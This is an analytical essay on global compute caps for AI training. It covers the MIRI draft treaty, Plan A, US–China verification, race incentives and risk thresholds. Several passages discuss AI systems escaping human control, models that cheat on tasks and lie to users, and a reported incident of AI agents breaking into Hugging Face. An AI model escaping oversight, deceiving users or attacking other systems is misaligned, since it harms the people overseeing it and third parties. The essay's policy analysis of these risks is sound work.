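A threshold that triggers testing can help against misuse, because a model does no such harm until someone asks it to. Testing comes too late if the danger is that the model will act against its developer, because a capable enough system could do so during training or testing. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to halt development before anyone trains such a system. Once one existed, governments would have to control how people used every copy as well as what they trained next, which would take much more intrusive monitoring.

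The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody would be left to learn from a failure on that scale, and the amount of training compute that would make one possible is unknown. A cap therefore has to be lower than the best estimate of where the danger begins. How much lower depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how much risk governments will accept.

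In an invented example, a government's best guess is that training a system able to escape human control would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. It is very unsure, so it treats the exponent as normally distributed around 28 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If it accepts a 10% chance that the cap is too high, it can set the cap at about 10^26 FLOP. For a 1% chance, the cap must be about 3 × 10^24, and for a 0.1% chance, about 2 × 10^23. Two governments that agree completely about the danger could therefore want caps hundreds of times apart because they accept different levels of risk.

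Scher and colleagues want a low tolerance for risk. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

On its own, this reasoning could justify banning almost any training run, since nobody can be certain that a model is safe, but experience with existing models limits it somewhat. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none had permanently escaped human control. That is fairly good evidence that the danger began at a higher level of compute, at least with the methods of the time. Scher and colleagues don't dispute this. They set their cap below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, largely to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

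### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft sets three limits on training a new model or improving an old one:

| Training compute | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Models this small have seemed innocuous, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval before training, then monitoring | Inspectors can see whether algorithms are improving despite the treaty |
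| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | The dangerous level is unknown, and methods will improve |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | Nobody can recall published models, but a treaty can restrict large changes to them |

Scher and colleagues compare the cap with two models that were near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable parameters, took about 5 × 10^24. The cap would have prohibited both. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

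Scher and colleagues admit that models trained at the cap will improve, perhaps a great deal, before any treaty takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model as good as R1 could be trained under the cap about 15 months after R1's release in January 2025, and one as good as gpt-oss-120B about 18 months after its release in August 2025. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the delays are 9 and 11 months. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 with the same cap would therefore probably allow new models about as good as those in the comparison.

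Under the draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP trigger strict checks. The developer's government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute before the run starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying. It can also grant exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

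The lower limit on further training would constrain developers in practice. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 model, which had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The estimated totals for the two models differ by about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is several times the limit. But the draft applies the limit to each run, so developers could get round it with a series of smaller runs.

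People could keep using the models that existed when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgement looks less sound now, because a year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. If models like that kept running, a ban on new training would leave much of the capacity for AI research in place, and inspectors would need to know what the models were being used for. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new model, and that it could become impossible as models improve.

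### Why the draft restricts research

How long a cap can keep out a dangerous system depends on its margin and on the pace of algorithmic progress. If such a system would take D operations to train today, the cap is K, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the cap lasts for

years = log(D / K) / log g

Suppose the dangerous level is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap in the draft. If training efficiency triples each year, the cap lasts 4.2 years. Making the cap ten times lower adds only 2.1 years, while cutting the efficiency gain to 1.5-fold a year adds about seven, so slowing research extends the cap's useful life far more than lowering the cap does. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. For a hundredfold margin to last 30 years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 17% a year, which would require an extremely effective research ban.

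Scher and colleagues argue that without restrictions on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps, which could give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a much larger saving for large runs. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would not be robust to one.

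The draft would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. An international research office would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. This distinction would be hard to apply, because a training method invented for a medical model may work just as well for a chatbot.

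#### Finding banned research

Besides interviewing researchers, American and Chinese officials would track where they worked and station auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly track the few hundred critical staff, but not everyone who might have a useful idea.

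Much of the banned research could take place on legal hardware that chip monitoring would not cover. Half of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100 chips, and the draft allows anyone to own sixteen without registering them. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with common equipment could pursue an alternative to today's methods, but add that a large secret effort would be easier to notice. The list of approved techniques provides another check, since an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence of banned research. This check works only if the developer submits the method for approval or inspectors find it in the code.

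A ban could still slow the field without catching everyone, because most researchers want legal, paid work, and ideas improve faster when people can publish them and hire others to build on them. I would be surprised if this slowdown were enough to hold progress to 17% a year for three decades, though no one has tried.

#### What the restrictions would cost

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. American law already makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech, and the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, many of them working on products that millions use.

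The treaty would also give governments central control of chips and the means to watch researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence that did obey its makers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near and hard to control may accept that comparison, but for anyone who thinks it is distant, the surveillance would be a definite harm accepted for a doubtful benefit.

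Enforcement could go further than in most arms treaties. Countries would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but the draft allows sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, because one uncontrolled superintelligence built anywhere would defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Other designs for a cap

Before the MIRI draft, an earlier proposal for a global compute cap also set its prohibition at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP and a yearly conference to review the cap. It defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would have excluded most of the operations in a modern training run, which use 16-bit precision or lower.

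*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier 2025 text published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three limits as the MIRI draft and describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study. The main difference is who decides. In the earlier text, a council of fifteen states would rule on most matters by majority vote, and a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto each and requires explicit approval. This makes a risky run less likely to go ahead, but it also makes it much more likely that one government will block a harmless run.

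In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button". They mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling but focus on enforcement. Chips might contain tamper-proof limits on the operations they perform, need a renewable licence to keep working, or shut down automatically when a cluster exceeds its allowance. A developer could not then break the cap simply by ignoring the law. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware methods are not ready to use. A limit built into new chips also does not restrict older chips.

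#### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different kind of agreement, called Plan A, and presents it as a detailed scenario. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident their systems are safe. The two governments would first find the world's AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

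Training would then continue at a controlled pace. The governments would try to slow the discovery of better algorithms and get most of the improvement from larger training runs. They would make nearly all AI research public immediately, including code and experiments, but keep models' parameters inside secure data centres. Outside experts could check developers' safety claims, and companies would have less reason to rush into risky new methods because their competitors would see any discovery right away.

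Publication would also help secret projects. The project very roughly guesses that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under this policy, compared with about 14% if researchers had to live and work inside sealed sites. It accepts this because secret projects would still lack chips, and because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

Plan A and the MIRI draft both start from the observation that ideas spread more easily than chips. The MIRI draft tries to prevent the discovery of new ideas, which requires supervising people. Plan A lets ideas spread and relies on supervising chips, so it fails if a secret project can do enough with the chips that inspectors miss.

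### Whether secret projects have become easier

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which backslashN called really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A had treated publishing algorithms as safe because it assumed inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, or might be already.

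Another commenter in the backslashN thread concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's designers expected. Training a frontier model takes less compute than they thought, and better algorithms seem easier to find. Plan A would make the algorithm problem worse by giving each new algorithm to the secret projects.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the more dangerous capabilities may still need a lot of compute. He guesses that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations. He adds that matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more, and that the company's next larger model may take around 1.5 × 10^27.

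The difference matters a good deal, because Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that inspectors could fully rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the rate used earlier for H100s, such clusters would need these times:

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 months | 12 years |
| 100,000 chips | 1 month | 14 months |

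If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous system, even the smaller cluster is a serious threat. If it takes 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, only a state able to hide a very large cluster could train one in a reasonable time. But better algorithms would make up that fifteenfold difference in about two and a half years if efficiency triples each year, or in a year and a half if it grows sixfold each year. Nesov may well be right about the models of 2026, but even then the protection would be temporary unless research slowed down.

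One branch of Plan A's scenario includes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029. A project that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days, so no proposed training cap would physically stop it from doing so. In the scenario, the project still progresses slowly, even with access to published algorithms, because it has far less compute for experiments than the declared projects. That reasoning is plausible if progress depends on many large experiments, but weaker if the important algorithms work at small scale.

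Low training-compute totals strengthen MIRI's case for restricting algorithms, but they don't make the restrictions easier to enforce. They also put the best models closer to a cap of 10^24 FLOP than outsiders had believed. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 100 times that much compute, which leaves less time before equally capable models can be trained under the cap.

### Ability and propensity

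To escape human control, a system has to be capable of it and also has to behave in a way that leads there. The chance of an escape is therefore

P(escape) = P(able) × P(acts against human intent, given that it is able)

Training compute provides evidence about the first probability but very little about the second, which researchers call the system's propensity. Propensity depends on the data a model learned from, the behaviour its training rewarded, and how well its developer noticed and corrected problems. Two developers could use the same number of operations and produce one model that accepts correction and another that resists it. Much of the difference might come from post-training, which can change a model's behaviour substantially while adding little to total training compute.

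No formula predicts propensity from compute the way scaling laws predict loss. Scher and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably choose a model's goals, because training adjusts billions of parameters whose workings nobody fully understands. They point out that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. They also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, good behaviour by weaker models would be poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

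In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left the incident outside the rules. A lower threshold could have brought it within them and given regulators a reason to examine the agents beforehand, but regulators could not have learned from the threshold that the agents would attack another company.

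Al Ramiah and colleagues see an advantage in a measure that ignores behaviour. Tests for dangerous abilities and propensities can cover only the failures that someone has thought of, whereas a compute limit doesn't require anyone to predict them. If a cap keeps every system too weak to escape, it hardly matters whether a system would try. This is the best argument for using compute limits against loss of control, and it supports a low cap much better than a high one. A cap set above the level where systems become able to escape gives no assurance, because control then depends entirely on whether they try.

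A trigger could still select powerful models for tests of propensity, but this would help only if the results could be trusted. Scher and colleagues don't trust them, because nobody can confidently predict how a model would act in situations unlike its training. Their cap avoids relying on such tests, but a company that had found a way to make its models safe would face the same limit of 10^24 FLOP as one that had never tried, unless it could persuade both the United States and China to grant an exception.

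## Whether a threshold slows a race between states

A government can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still rush to build it because it expects a rival to do the same. Baker and colleagues see signs of this in both Washington and Beijing. Technology lobbyists appear to have turned Congress against strict safety rules by arguing that they would give China the lead over America. China's government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

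A common compute threshold might ease this pressure by giving both governments a specific limit to check. If each can see that the other is training within that limit, neither has to rush for fear that the other has already exceeded it.

### How verification changes the best choice

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. How confident a state must be depends on what it wants. The table gives invented payoffs for two kinds of state, one that most wants both sides to keep to a cap and one that most wants to win.

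| Outcome | Cautious state | Ambitious state |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the cap | 4 | 3 |
| It breaks the cap, its rival doesn't | 3 | 4 |
| Both break the cap | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps to the cap, its rival doesn't | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the rival complies. The cautious state expects 4p from complying and 3p + (1 − p) from cheating, so it complies if p is above one half. Verifying that the rival is complying can therefore be enough to persuade it to comply too.

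If its rival complies with probability p, the ambitious state has an expected payoff of 3p from complying and 3p + 1 from cheating, so it does better by cheating whatever the value of p. Reassuring it about its rival therefore doesn't help, but the risk of getting caught might. Suppose inspectors detect a violation with probability d, early enough for the rival to abandon the cap too and cancel the advantage. Against a rival that otherwise complies, cheating then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. Complying has a payoff of 3, so the state does better by complying if d is above one third.

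The detection rate a treaty needs rises with the value of winning. If winning alone is worth V instead of 4, the state complies only if

d > (V − 3) / (V − 1)

For V = 10, inspectors would have to catch 78% of violations in time. A treaty therefore needs much better inspection if the states expect the winner to dominate permanently than if they expect any lead to be brief.

### Warning as a weaker bargain

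States that won't accept a cap might still agree to warn each other about large training runs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a treaty under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let monitors follow it. Both could keep developing AI with less fear of being surprised by the other. Daley thinks this is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that expected such a monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival.

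The simple game also leaves out the risk that inspection exposes secrets. Records that show whether a run stayed below the threshold could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and which sites do national-security work. Daley describes a cycle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear grows. Better analytical tools can make this worse, because the other side can use them to learn more secrets from the same records.

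The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 faced a similar problem. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

### Equal caps with unequal algorithms

Two states that obey the same cap can still build models of very different capability. If one side's algorithms are r times as efficient as the other's, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, its lead at the cap is

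lead in years = log r / log g

If one side trains three times as efficiently as its rival, its run of 10^24 FLOP has three times the effective compute of a rival run of the same size. The rival needs about seven months to catch up if its efficiency improves sixfold a year, and a year if it improves threefold.

The more efficient side had that advantage before the treaty, but its rival might have made up for it with more chips. Suppose that without a treaty, the leader in chips would have trained with 10^26 FLOP and its challenger with 10^25, and that the challenger's methods are three times as efficient. The leader would then have had 3.3 times the challenger's effective compute. Once a cap of 10^24 FLOP binds both, the challenger has three times the leader's effective compute, so the equal limit reverses their ranking even though both comply.

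Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's total computing power, and that this lead is worth one to two years of progress. The formula gives a similar range, from 1.3 years if progress is sixfold a year to 2.1 years if it is threefold. American companies also seem to have better methods. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes China as well behind in both compute and the ability to advance algorithms. A cap on single training runs would therefore remove the American advantage in training compute, but the advantage in methods would remain until Chinese developers learned or copied them.

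Plan A would give up more of the American lead, since it would make algorithms public and let China nearly catch up in chips. Forethought notes that the United States would have less than twice China's compute by 2040, compared with ten times before the deal. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason to expect China to agree, because an enforced tie benefits the country that is behind. But if the agreement later collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed.

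In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington needs the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a slowdown that preserves the American lead. A cap on the compute used in a single training run might appeal to both governments because it would let China match the size of American training runs while the United States kept its larger stock of chips. How much China would gain from this depends on what else the chips can be used for.

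### What a limit on single runs leaves free

A state could use its spare chips for many runs that stay within the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, enough for more than 1,200 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. A rival with a tenth of the chips could manage about 120. Neither would exceed the threshold, but the first could test ten times as many ideas and keep the best result. The MIRI draft would limit this by requiring approval for each run above 10^22 FLOP.

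Much of a laboratory's research consists of smaller experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative report in which a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. A company like that could do most of its work without approaching a cap on single runs.

A larger chip stock also lets a state deploy a permitted model more widely. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an H100 at 40% utilisation could generate 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, 100,000 chips could run a million copies. Real systems are often less efficient at generating text, but the state with ten times the chips could still run ten times as many copies in its factories, armed forces or AI laboratories.

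Governments could extend a treaty to these activities. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff to limit autonomous AI research and the models a company runs internally. But the parties would have to agree on which uses to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but barely explains how they would negotiate what to permit. A fixed cap avoids that negotiation except when someone wants to change the number.

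### How unused chips tempt a state to leave

If a treaty limits training runs but not chips, its parties can accumulate an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability if the limit ended. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and one state owns 320,000 H100s that serve customers. If it left the treaty, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap, in 90 days. That increase in compute is worth about four to six years of algorithmic progress at the rates used here. The first attempt might go badly because its engineers would have no recent experience with runs that size, but the state would still be strongly tempted to leave.

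In the game, overhang raises V. If V grows from 10 to 50 while the treaty is in force, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 78% to 96%. Inspections that were adequate when the parties signed might not be a decade later, even if they still caught cheating at the same rate.

Forethought applies this concern to Plan A, which would slow software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips continued to grow. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have access to powerful published techniques that the treaty barred them from using. A government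 that suspected a rival of preparing to break out would be tempted to break out first.

A secret project would gain less than one that could use all of the country's compute. In the forum thread *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders expects a secret project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. A state that breaks the limit openly leaves inspectors nothing to uncover, so only the other side's response can deter it.

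Plan A would deter violations through mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country, and if one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres. Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat, because the victim would lose its own data centres too, and the violator might already have copied its new model elsewhere. Retaliation could also come too late if a president hesitated for a few days.

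Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first, which is to stop the growth in chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed to, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be politically very hard. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and models may be harder to make safe when they improve through new methods instead of more compute. For slowing a race, I find the case for limiting chips persuasive, because a limit reduces both the reward for leaving the treaty and the chance of leaving unnoticed.

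### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes a summit with few breakthroughs. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

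Days later President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. None of these measures is a compute limit. The accord's full text could contain a compute figure, but China isn't a party to it.

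An incident channel is weaker than the advance declarations that Daley considers, because states use it only after something has gone wrong. Even this cooperation may be fragile. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal to cooperate, despite the progress at the summit.

People outside government disagree on what to ask for. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to explore ways to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also supports talking, but rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments as low. In November, Amodei (2026) praised the new incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called for the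 United States to maintain its export controls.

### Confidence, or a race in algorithms

A threshold can slow a race even if it measures capability badly, because a government's fears depend on what it knows about its rival. *A new model for compute center verification*, a forum post, argues that countries sacrifice safety for speed partly because they can't tell whether others have done the same. If even a few important countries opened their large training centres to checks, those outside the scheme would have less reason to suspect them of this. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also expect verification to help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. A first agreement would also give both sides practice in counting chips and settling disputes, which any stricter treaty would need.

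The argument against is that states would shift the race to whatever a cap doesn't limit. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, and the major navies then competed in building large cruisers until a second treaty limited those in 1930. Under a compute cap, states would get ahead by finding better algorithms, which rivals can't detect in satellite images. Each government could verify the other's compliance and still fear that the other had made a breakthrough. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can confirm compliance with a limit on operations without establishing that the limit achieves its purpose.

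A race in algorithms alone might still be slower. In 2024 the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency was growing threefold, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold. Under a binding cap, training compute would stop growing, and efficiency would have to improve about twelvefold a year to keep that pace. Researchers might not manage that, even with the chips that a cap on large runs would free for experiments.

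That comparison assumes that larger training runs were still driving progress, which Anthropic's disclosure puts in doubt. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have changed little about how the company made most of its 2026 models. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forced it to make them differently, but inspectors would find it much harder to spot a violation of the lower cap in time.

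## Choosing one number for three aims

A low cap is hard to verify, but a high one may change little. How much each problem matters to a government depends on what it wants from a treaty. The table shows which cap would best suit each aim if it were the treaty's only purpose.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred level | Below the scale at which dangerous capabilities first appear, and much lower for biology | Far below the estimated danger level, for example 10^24 FLOP | High enough for inspectors to check, perhaps 10^26 FLOP |
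| Trigger or cap | Trigger for testing, security and limits on publishing parameters | Cap | Trigger for advance notice, or an equal cap |
| Operations counted | All training, with an addition for distillation | All training, including changes to existing models | Whatever both sides can count in the same way |
| Direction of revision | Down as algorithms improve, up as defences improve | Down, until researchers can make powerful systems safe | Rarely, and only together |
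| Worse error | Catching too little | Catching too little, by a wide margin | Catching more than inspectors can check |

The race column is the least certain because it assumes that both governments mainly want reassurance. If they don't, a government ahead in chips might want a different limit from one ahead in algorithms, because an equal cap removes the advantage in chips but not the one in algorithms.

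### What the three aims can share

Much of the treaty would be the same whatever its purpose. All three aims need an inventory of chips and a common way to count operations, and benefit from developers declaring large runs in advance. If a developer gives two months' notice of a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a government worried about misuse can arrange tests and check the laboratory's security, a government worried about loss of control can object before training starts, and a rival is not taken by surprise.

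The parties could also share a cumulative count of training compute, although it may become less informative. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for the strongest version of o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining grew four- to fivefold a year. A total that understates the effect of reasoning training would harm all three aims, so it gives the parties no reason to count differently from one another.

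Governments are more likely to disagree over the level. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would need ten months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a month for 10^25 and three days for 10^24. Because longer runs are harder to hide, a government that fears a rival's secret project would be most comfortable with a threshold of 10^26. That threshold gives the least protection against loss of control, and it would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of which a government worried about misuse would want to test. A threshold of 10^24 would suit a government worried about loss of control, but one worried about secret projects couldn't check whether rivals were complying.

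A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable compromise as a trigger for declarations. It covers many of the models that matter for misuse, and failing to declare a model is less serious than training a forbidden one. It works much less well as a cap. Anyone who wants a hundredfold safety margin would probably think it too high, inspectors would already struggle to verify it, and it would forbid new models of a size that many companies train.

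A treaty can avoid part of this conflict by setting two numbers, a trigger and a higher cap, as the MIRI draft does. Governments concerned with misuse would then get their tests at the lower number, but the parties would still have to agree on the cap, where their aims differ most.

### What a threshold may decide

Two proposals can use the same number and have opposite effects. Anthropic recommends 10^25 FLOP as one of the conditions for requiring developers to test their models and report on them, and its chief executive, Amodei, considers a halt or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" uses the same figure as an example of a ceiling.

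Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter. In their view, a threshold mainly lets regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and makes companies put enough resources into understanding the risks. They would let regulators require precautions based on compute alone, provided developers could drop them later if they proved unnecessary.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute should only identify models for closer examination, because it is too poor a proxy to establish that a risk is acceptable. Other industries use risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that a terrorist acquires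 a biological weapon. Nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Their method requires governments to specify which risk they mean before they decide how much of it is acceptable, a step that a shared compute threshold lets them skip. They must then decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Governments with different aims would probably disagree on all of this. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give anyone estimating risk an incentive to produce an artificially low figure. That incentive would be even stronger for a state judging its own programme under a treaty.

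Scher and Thiergart used a limit on large training runs as one of three examples in their study of verification, mainly because it illustrated the available methods well. They did not present it as the best policy. They suggested that an ideal agreement might allow development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They thought the field understood AI safety too poorly to discuss such a rule in detail, so they used pretraining compute as a stand-in.

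A year later Scher was the lead author of the MIRI draft, which bases a hard cap on compute. The two positions are compatible. If nobody can write a convincing safety case, someone who fears an irreversible disaster may prefer a crude prohibition to a better rule that nobody can yet apply.

The cost of each kind of mistake explains much of the disagreement. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of failing to catch a dangerous one, and F the cost of applying the rule to a harmless one. Applying the rule is worthwhile if

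p > F / (F + M)

The table uses invented costs and the earlier example of a government whose best guess for the danger level is 10^28 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in the exponent.

| Rule | F | M | Apply it when p exceeds | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cap, if society could recover from the harm | 200 | 1,000 | 17% | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
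| Cap, if it could not | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |

The two caps differ by a factor of about 7,000, even though they use the same estimate of where the danger begins. More research on that estimate would help, but it wouldn't show how bad the harm would be or how much a forbidden model would have been worth. The figure for the duty to test also assumes that the tests work.

A filter and a cap can look similar in practice. The MIRI draft allows exceptions above its cap, and Heim and Koessler would allow precautions before anyone has proved a danger. The difference is when a developer has to provide evidence. A developer that wants a precaution lifted under a filter can train the model and show the test results, whereas one that wants an exception to a cap has to make its case before there is a model to test. Someone who thinks the danger may appear during training has good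 reason to insist on a cap, but someone mainly worried about what customers will do with the finished model does not.

### Agreeing on a number but not on its purpose

People often accept the same rule for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these incompletely theorised agreements, and argued that they let a society make decisions without first resolving its deepest disputes. A speed limit can satisfy one voter who wants fewer deaths and another who wants less noise, and a compute limit can work the same way.

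Anthropic's June 2026 framework, a domestic example, already applies a single set of criteria to four categories of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three (Anthropic, 2026). A legislator could vote for it because of any one of these risks.

The parties will need to revise a limit such as 10^25 FLOP, because what developers can do with that much compute changes over time, but agreeing on a new number is difficult. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a threshold in both directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous capabilities then need less compute. Regulators might raise it if the models it covers prove harmless, or if society becomes better at dealing with attacks and failures. Better algorithms and cheaper chips can also be a reason to raise it, since they bring more developers with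 few resources within its scope. Both sides in a review could therefore cite better algorithms to support their position.

Governments that accept the same threshold for different reasons may later disagree about whether to change it. Suppose three governments agree on a trigger of 10^25 FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After three years, a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cover the capabilities that 10^25 covered at the start. The government worried about loss of control asks for that number or a lower one. The government worried about misuse might agree, unless hospitals and power companies have repaired their software well enough to make older models less dangerous. The third government, which joined to avoid being surprised by a rival, objects that a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could cross the lower threshold in a little over a day.

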